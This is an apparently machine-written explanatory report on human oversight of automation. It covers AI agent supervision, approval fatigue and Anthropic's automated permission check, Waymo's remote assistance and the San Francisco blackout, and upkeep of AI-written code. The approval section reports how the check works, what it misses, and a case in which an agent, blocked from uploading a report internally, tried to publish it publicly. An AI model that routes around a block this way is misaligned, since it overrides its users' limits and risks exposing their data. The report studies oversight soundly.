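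The supervisor could nearly eliminate the delay by spending only 90 seconds on each answer, but would examine each question less carefully. If the agents carried on without waiting, they would raise 40 questions an hour and the supervisor could examine only 30, so the other ten actions would go ahead unseen. An automated check that settled nine out of ten questions would leave about four an hour, or eight minutes' work for the supervisor.

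The supervisor also has to decide which agent to help first, and the agents give little indication of how urgent their requests are. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as insistently as they would with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with older research on human-machine teamwork, which held that a machine can interrupt its human colleagues at sensible times only if it has some model of what they are doing.

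### Meta-work and junior staff

People at Anthropic are doing more meta-work, which means managing agents by instructing them, building monitors for them and checking their output. According to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Some employees wrote specifications for groups of agents or gave agents performance reviews. Others built an agent to sort other agents' requests, or had one agent check another's work. A team that used to write short text for the company's website handed that work to AI and began writing prompts and tests for it.

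These are shares of sessions, so they do not mean that people spend 22% of the working week on meta-work. Some supervision also happens outside the sessions. Time in meetings rose by 20% in a year for the median employee, and by 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but employees may also have more to discuss when agents do the routine coding and people spend their time deciding what to build.

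Junior people made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, while their share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size in a year, so the number of juniors may well have risen. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻.

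Junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which agents now do well. Managers now care more about judgement and the ability to work independently, and less about technical expertise. That makes sense for a job that is mostly directing agents, but it is unclear how newcomers will acquire that judgement. The same problem arises at the law firm whose juniors no longer write certain first drafts. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers. One company can avoid the problem for years by hiring people trained elsewhere, but this does not work if every company does it.

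### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks for permission often enough, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive supervisor will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Their settings are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run practically any command without asking. The frequent requests seem to have led many people to stop supervising individual actions.

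Anthropic then tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about which commands they approved. They rejected the dangerous command in only 13.6% of cases, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. From the counts that Anthropic published, one can work out how often the two agreed:

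| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Having someone approve every action would have added a lot of work while barely improving safety.

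Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the vigilance decrement, though people who hurry may also reach the fiftieth request sooner. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But testers would have to be much less careful than developers to account for a gap this large.

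The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two methods themselves, and they may have chosen differently for risky projects.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

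Giving people fewer decisions does not guarantee that they will make them well. They also have to care about the job, which is not one of Passi and Singh's four conditions.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant discussed exercises with the course's 159 students, and the tutors had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

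The tutors thought the workload was manageable and were free to do the reviews in their own way. But they found the reviews repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had become tutors to help students, and reviewing the assistant seemed to have little to do with that. Over the term, they mentioned the reviews less and less in their weekly meetings.

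The tutors had good reason to doubt their influence. The researchers used their comments only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them change the assistant. At the same time, the researchers redesigned the tutors' screen so that tutors could filter conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive feedback on their comments.

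The filter was popular because it let tutors choose conversations they found stimulating. Sharing created a sense of community, but all but one of the tutors rated the task as no more sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact the work normally involved. In the questionnaires, the tutors reported feeling more competent, but they still didn't know whether their comments mattered. A better screen couldn't solve that, because the comments weren't regularly used to change the assistant.

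The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the redesign from those of practice or approaching exams. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. It does suggest that a job with a light workload can still be a bad one, and that showing people what happened to their corrections might help more than giving them fewer items to review. Letting people choose stimulating conversations could leave the dull ones unreviewed.

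### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct. There is too much to read, so they rely on quick impressions. Their skills also fade from disuse, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

They add that this could affect the agents too. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired people approve confident summaries without examining them, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This could happen unintentionally if developers treat approval as a sign of good work.

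The argument combines a short-term loss of attention with a long-term loss of skill. The evidence is much better for the loss of attention, which fits the testers' results well. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and studies of AI use in general, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of this evidence comes from following people who supervise agents over several years.

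Practice could also make people better supervisors. Someone who has worked with an agent for 750 sessions may write code less fluently than before but know much more about where the agent goes wrong. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often may be an example. Mitchell and colleagues counter that people can't count on adapting to agents as they did to search engines, because agents take actions instead of only returning results to evaluate, and agents' abilities may change faster than people can learn about them. That is a good reason not to rely on adaptation alone, but it doesn't show that supervisors get worse overall.

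Code quality shows no sign of declining so far. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that developers at Anthropic deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. However, developers have to notice a fault before they can reverse the code, so these figures could result from either good code or inattentive reviewers.

### Asking people less often

Software can settle routine cases so that people can save their attention for a few important decisions instead of approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this approach, but unlike its more optimistic supporters, they doubt that better tools are enough without changes to how an organisation runs the job.

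Anthropic's check, for example, automatically allows actions that only read information and edits to files within the project, because developers can review and undo those edits later. Other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to an AI model that judges whether they are dangerous and whether the user has authorised them. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The check blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user.

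In the company's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. At those rates, if 20 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous and every blocked action went to a person, that person would receive about 57 requests, about 17 of them dangerous.

| | Approve every action | Approve only what the check blocks |
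|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 57 |
| Dangerous requests | 20 | 17 |
| Share that are dangerous | 0.2% | 30% |
| Time at 10 seconds each | 28 hours | 10 minutes |

With so few requests, the person could spend two minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Dangerous actions would no longer be rare among the requests, so they should be easier to spot. But about three dangerous actions would go ahead unseen, so the organisation would still need backups and a way to undo changes.

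Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work may not expect it to delete anything permanently. Users know what they meant, so they are better placed to judge this, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

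A check of this kind is also meant to catch dangerous actions, not bad work. Every step the agent took with the fruit flies was harmless, so even a careful reading of its permission requests would not have revealed that it was using the wrong method. A scientist could have caught the error by asking for the plan beforehand or inspecting a calculation afterwards. Users seem to engage more with plans than with permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contained a mistake, but the rejections show that people don't automatically approve whatever an agent proposes.

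Selective supervision is easiest where software can test the result. Reid and colleagues describe programming as an exception because its errors tend to surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. A law firm that required as few approvals as a software company does would therefore need to spend more time reviewing the finished documents.

When software handles the routine cases, people get less practice, and Gan and Gan's model suggests that an organisation will have less reason to pay for training as the software improves. Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors regularly work without AI, take breaks, rotate between tasks and learn which errors to expect. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as airports show screeners fictional weapons. A supervisor who misses several could take a break or retrain.

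Employers could also look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records can become surveillance of staff, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. Someone who knows their employer times reviews can leave a request open for two minutes without reading it. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat, provided the errors resemble the agent's real mistakes.

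Mitchell and colleagues also want whoever approves an agent's work to have nothing to gain from approving it. That would rule out the usual arrangement, in which developers supervise agents doing the developers' own tasks. Having a second reviewer for every task would use up much of the time that agents save, so it seems practical only for the few actions that would be hard to reverse. Passi and Singh recommend that employers set aside time, training and staff for supervision and specify who may stop an agent, instead of adding reviews to an already full workload.

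## What do the people behind driverless vehicles do?

A driverless car, like an AI agent, can usually stop and wait for a person, but it blocks the street if it stops in the wrong place. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the leading American robotaxi service. Its software does the driving, but taxi drivers also clean up after passengers, talk to the police after a crash and notice flat tyres. Waymo and its contractors divide that work among several groups of people.

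In February 2026 Edward Markey, an American senator, asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. All seven replied in writing, including Waymo and Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries. According to Waymo's reply, remote assistance agents answer questions that the cars send them, which range from whether a car is empty or clean to what route it should take round an obstacle. The most experienced agents form an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to passengers and the police, arranges towing and collects data for regulators.

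If nobody can get a car moving remotely, a roadside crew or tow truck has to fetch it. At the depots, mechanics repair the cars, electricians maintain the chargers and other workers get the cars ready for passengers. Some of these workers used to drive for Lyft, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor from San Francisco's depots who had found human faeces and worse in the cars. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet*, blames the lack of a driver to deter such behaviour. Workers have to clean up these messes before the next passenger gets in, though one worker's account, in a publication openly hostile to Waymo, can't show how common they are.

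Public employees do some of the work too. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. Waymo said it had more than halved its emergency calls about passengers.

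### One request for help

When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, Waymo's system sends a question to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent looks at the scene, answers, and then waits for a question from another car.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggests a route to a car that needs to rejoin the road, and the car's software decides when to follow it. The software detects a cyclist about to cross the car's path, so the car waits. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so.

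Waymo says an answer to a car's request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent responds. The car can send a request even when it could confidently continue. A count of requests would therefore overstate how often a car needs a person.

In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes and watches for hazards. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff don't do this. Tesla said it allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, for example to get it out of a dangerous position without waiting for a crew. Waymo's agents have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

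The connection delay matters much more for remote driving than for suggesting a route. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver watching video delayed by that much could misjudge the distance to a pedestrian. An agent who only suggests a route can tolerate the delay if the car checks for pedestrians itself.

### What the companies told Markey

Markey's staff followed up the letters with further questions and published the results in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

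| Company | Where agents work | Driving licence | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
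| Zoox | United States | US | 333 at worst |

Markey criticised Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo answered that it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and leaves the most complex emergencies to its American team. A licence is a rather indirect test of whether someone can give a car correct guidance. Error rates for agents in the two countries would be better evidence, but Waymo gave none.

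Assisting from abroad adds a tenth of a second of delay, which is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to look at the scene and answer. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

A more serious problem is that an agent may give the wrong answer. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. All the companies said that their software would reject unsafe advice. Software can compare a suggested route with what its sensors detect, but if it requested help because it could not reliably identify what they detected, it may have no independent way to check the answer.

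The letters also describe different shifts. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company published error rates by time of day, so it is unclear whether the longer shifts cause more mistakes.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called this a trade secret and also withheld its staffing ratios and information about any incidents in which an agent's advice had contributed to a crash or near miss. Motional said no such incidents had occurred. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now, but this does not show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

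Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on how much its agents help. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, which adds up to roughly 700,000 minutes a week for 400,000 rides. Even if the agents never paused, that would be less than two minutes per ride on average. This is too little for people to be secretly driving the cars for most of the journey, as some critics suspect, but a car could still need a few seconds of help on every trip.

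### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays.

By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). With the same 70 agents, there would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent, though Waymo may have added staff.

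Such ratios are hard to compare between companies. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, cites a *New York Times* report that Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, had 1.5 workers for every taxi. That is 65 times Waymo's ratio, but if it counts everyone on the payroll, it doesn't show that Cruise's cars needed 65 times as much help.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each request takes one minute to answer. Then 50 requests arrive every minute on average and keep 50 agents busy, leaving 20 free to handle normal variation in demand.

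If each car needs help twice as often, 100 requests arrive every minute. The agents handle 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car that needs help will wait more than four minutes. Even if requests then return to normal, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute, so the queue lasts another 15 minutes.

The backlog won't grow indefinitely if cars stop while they wait, because a stopped car sends no new requests. In this example, it levels off when about 900 cars, or 30% of the fleet, are stopped at any moment. The 2,100 cars still moving each send a request every half hour, which makes 70 requests a minute, the most the agents can handle. Each request then takes about 13 minutes.

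The company could keep the backlog from growing by putting 30 more agents on duty, shortening the average answer from 60 seconds to 42, or reducing the cars' requests for help by 30%. These figures are invented, but Waymo faced the same choices after a real surge in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this check as a precaution in its early days and that the check had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

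At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the regulator a written account. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the company reported no notable difficulty there for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

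When the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking traffic, and they had to move it to make room for other crews. This account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which combines records from the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments.

Later that afternoon, a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call. City staff phoned Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers also handled 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day.

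The city counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The city warned that its staff had been too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars were hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the area affected by the power cut made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Several accounts misreported the stops as about 1,600 frozen cars. The total also includes stops for ordinary traffic. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove away by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, the company's crews or tow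 trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two. City records show that emergency workers moved cars in at least four incidents.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Spread over 11 hours, that is about 11 a minute, and 70 agents could easily handle that many requests at a minute each. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer to answer, or arrived when the agents were already busy. Waymo didn't say how many requests there were or how many agents were on duty, so outsiders can't tell which.

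Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems right about the queue, since the cars behaved as intended. But Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if agents deal with each car separately.

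The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls, and Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text message.

Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alarm that warns staff when questions from cars about dark signals surge. Waymo can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue sooner than hiring would, but it removes a human check at intersections where cars used to ask for one. The change is safe only if the cars were usually right before anyone answered. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

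### New situations

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre, agreeing to limit where people could order cars, and providing a team that could take manual control of stuck ones. Cars still blocked intersections, and several ran out of battery, which more remote agents could not have fixed. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that tow trucks could not get through the traffic, so the cars stayed there for two hours.

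Remote assistance is also of little use when a car doesn't detect that it needs help. In May, a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée entered a closed motorway lane, swerved through the cones and accelerated past a lorry and construction workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the button for support, but nobody answered until the car had left the motorway. Waymo suspended its motorway service and recalled the software on some cars because cars had entered construction zones. It resumed motorway trips in four areas in late July.

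Koopman argues that driverless cars often fail to notice when a situation is new to them and so don't ask for help. Waymo's agents wait for questions and do not watch the cars continuously. A company could pay people to watch, but it would need far more staff, and those watching would probably miss rare problems after a long quiet period. A passenger may be the first person to notice a problem, which is a good reason to answer support calls from the car quickly.

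Waymo issued three federal recalls between December and August, as many as in the previous 22 months. One concerned cars driving into floodwater. Its fleet had grown from about 700 in early 2025 to nearly 4,000, and it had entered new cities. Waymo says that unusual situations are becoming less frequent relative to the size of its operations. This can be true even if the total number is rising. If each car had half as many problems but there were five times as many cars, a city's emergency services would deal with two and a half times as many.

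The rarity of these situations is also debatable. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that large crowds are normal in a big city. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the American road safety regulator, wrote in July that emergency scenes were not rare cases either, and that driverless vehicles showed "a clear pattern" of interfering with emergency workers.

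### The crash record

Waymo's record on serious crashes is much better. The company told Markey that, over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In August it put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 94%, so there is no sign that expansion has worsened its record.

This is strong evidence, although Waymo made the comparison itself. It covers a large distance and counts crashes that other people caused as well as those that Waymo's cars caused. The result depends on how closely the human benchmark matches the roads and times of day on which Waymo operates. Serious crashes are also rare enough that the percentage can change as the cars drive more miles, which is one reason not to give much weight to the difference between 90% and 94%.

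Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a cyclist who entered a crossing against a red light and hit the side of a stopped Waymo, and a driver in Phoenix who hit one from behind after it braked for a dog. In both cases the other person seems largely responsible, but the Waymo's unexpected stop may have contributed. In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a child near a school at drop-off time, after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Waymo says no human driver could have slowed down as quickly, but a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly.

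Crash counts don't include delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. A passenger deciding whether a Waymo is safer than an ordinary taxi can reasonably rely mainly on the crash record, but a city planning for an earthquake needs to know how quickly hundreds of stopped cars can be moved.

The crash record reflects the work of the agents, roadside crews and mechanics as well as the software. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributes without knowing how often people help the cars and how often those people give wrong answers.

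## How are automated systems maintained and stress-tested?

Waymo's cars need mechanics and programmers even when they drive well, because a working system can fail without anyone making an obvious mistake. Mechanical parts wear out. Software faults are instead present from the start and cause failures only when particular inputs expose them, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program can also start to fail because its surroundings change. Other companies or teams may update or withdraw programs it depends on, and its inputs drift away from those its designers expected. A patch that fixes one fault may also interact with another part of the system and create a new one.

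### What photocopier technicians knew

The anthropologist Julian Orr, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied the company's repair technicians for 15 years. *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* (Orr, 2000) describes a small copier that Xerox sold as able to print on card. It did so for about a month, until the feeder wore down and the card began to jam. The company didn't allow technicians the time or parts to rebuild the feeder as often as necessary.

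Another machine suddenly began making very pale copies. The technician could find no cause and, with nothing left to try, changed the toner, which fixed the problem. A user then mentioned refilling the bottle with toner for a different model, in which all the electrical charges were reversed.

In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand retells one of Orr's stories about an upgrade. Xerox had fitted a copier with a new circuit board that, unlike the old one, didn't burn out when a certain part short-circuited. Instead, the machine shut down and displayed the error code E053, which could have many causes. The manual's page for E053 listed several components to replace, but not the faulty one. Two technicians spent four hours on the problem and found that running the machine until it failed enough times sometimes produced a second code, and the manual's page for that code led to the right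 part. One of them told the story to colleagues, who would otherwise have had to work it out again.

Xerox's managers saw copier repair as what Orr calls the "rote repair of identical broken machines". The engineers who designed the copiers wrote the manuals with management, as decision trees, without the technicians. But the machines varied, new faults kept appearing, and about half of the problems came from how customers used the machines. Technicians learned about these problems mostly by talking to each other, often over breakfast.

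Orr also reports that most calls were routine and that technicians diagnosed them almost automatically. The manuals failed in the remaining hard cases, and so did the expert system, a diagnostic program that Xerox spent years developing. Technicians who saw it in 1991 said it covered only common faults, which they could already fix.

Xerox's researchers then built Eureka, a database in which technicians could share tips. After two months of a French trial, the 40 technicians who used it had parts costs and service times about 10% lower than those of 40 similar colleagues without it. When Orr watched technicians use a later version in Canada, almost all of them said it had been useful, but he rarely saw anyone consult it, and only about 20% had written a tip. A small group of writers can still help everyone else, but Orr noticed that people who had serviced a machine for ten years had trouble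 picking out anything to write down because they found their own methods unremarkable.

He also explains why companies keep creating repair work. A design team can easily prove how much it saved by choosing a cheaper part, but the savings from a better part are spread over years of service calls and are hard to credit to anyone.

### Toil and error budgets

Google gives much of its maintenance work to site reliability engineers, who write software as well as keep services running. It wants to get rid of the part of their job it calls toil. Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines this as work that tends to be manual, repetitive, reactive and possible to automate, leaves no lasting improvement, and increases in proportion to the size of the service. Restarting a program every morning is toil, but clearing out years of confusing alarm settings isn't, though it may be just as dull, because it leaves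 the service better than before.

Google tries to keep toil below 50% of each engineer's time. Some toil is unavoidable because engineers take turns on call. In a team of six, each engineer typically spends one week in six on call and another as the backup, or 33% of their time. In a team of eight, this falls to 25%. Google's surveys found that engineers spent an average of about 33% of their time on toil, though some reported none and others 80%. If a team exceeds the limit, the developers who built the service take on the excess work until the team's load falls back to 50%. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* points out that this encourages developers to build systems that don't need manual help. It also recommends no more than two incidents per on-call shift, so that the engineer has time to repair each one properly and review what happened.

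Work that requires judgement can still be toil if a better design would make it unnecessary. By this standard, confirming that a Waymo car could cross a dark intersection was probably toil, since the work grew with the fleet and Waymo later found a way to reduce it. The definition doesn't account for Bainbridge's point that routine work keeps people familiar with a system, so a team that eliminates its toil needs another way to practise.

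Google doesn't try to prevent every failure. Its *Embracing Risk* argues that someone with a 99% reliable phone can't tell whether a website is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable, while each such improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last. Google's developers want to release new features quickly, while its reliability engineers want fewer changes because any change might break something. The two groups settle this by agreeing on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept in a given period. A 2015 article published by the computing association USENIX describes a budget set every quarter.

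Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so a service with a promised availability of 99.9% over that period can be down for 0.1% of it, or 43.2 minutes.

| Availability | Outage allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

If a new release causes a 30-minute outage in the first week, the developers have 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime left. They can keep releasing features until they use those up, and then they normally have to stop and work on reliability. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target can fail 250 of them.

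A simple count gives every failure the same weight, which is a serious weakness. Google gives the example of a contacts app that might fail to display some profile pictures or might show one person's private contacts to another. Google would shut the service down to fix the second problem, even though the shutdown would use up far more of the error budget than the original fault. Error budgets work well for failures that are frequent, minor and easy to reverse, but they are little help with a failure that should never happen, because nobody would agree on a monthly allowance for it.

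### Maintaining AI systems

Products built on AI models need another kind of upkeep. When a supplier retires a model, a company that uses it may have to move to a new version, and its engineers can't read through the new model to see what has changed. So they keep a set of test cases and rerun them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

A model with a higher total score can still fail cases that the old model passed. If the old model passed 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new one passes 910, the new model may have fixed 40 cases and broken 30. Somebody has to look at those 30 and decide whether they matter. People also have to update the test cases, because customers start asking for new things and the old cases gradually stop resembling real use.

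AI systems also write a lot of the code that people and other AI systems will have to maintain. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether this code is harder to build on. They took real programming tasks, deleted some of the existing functions and had an AI agent write them again. Then they gave an agent a further task, once on top of the agent's code and once on top of the original human code. Both versions passed the same tests before the second task began. These are the success rates on the benchmark with the longest tasks:

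| Model | Building on human code | Building on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 36.7% |

The results on the smallest benchmark were mixed, but all four models could be compared on only 16 of its tasks, so Claude's 6-point gain there came from a single task. Across all the benchmarks, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human code did better in 64% of them. Each agent tried each task only once, so some of the differences are due to chance, but chance should have affected both versions equally. Newer models may do better.

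Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which a reviewer could easily miss.

People may find AI-assisted code easier to work with than these results imply. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended their code without AI. The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common, and a developer had worked with the assistant on all the AI-assisted code. It therefore can't show how people would cope with code that an agent wrote alone.

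Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, tracked 508 files created by AI agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 public projects. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes as the human files. Bug fixes made up 12% of all changes to the AI files and 17% of all changes to the human files. These results are fairly reassuring, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may have avoided the AI files because they were hard to understand, or that some of the files may not have been in use.

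People made 83% of the changes to the AI files. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by account name, so a change that a developer wrote with AI but saved under their own name would count as human. The figure is good evidence that people were still responsible for most of the upkeep, but weaker evidence that they wrote the changes themselves.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on code before and after about 302,600 changes made by AI tools. The tools introduced 484,366 problems. Nearly 90% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about three security problems for every two they fixed.

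Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old as for those less than three months old. This suggests developers fix most problems early or not at all, although the older and newer changes came from different mixtures of tools and projects. The study didn't compare AI-made changes with changes made by people, so it doesn't show that AI tools leave more problems than human programmers do.

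### Causing failures on purpose

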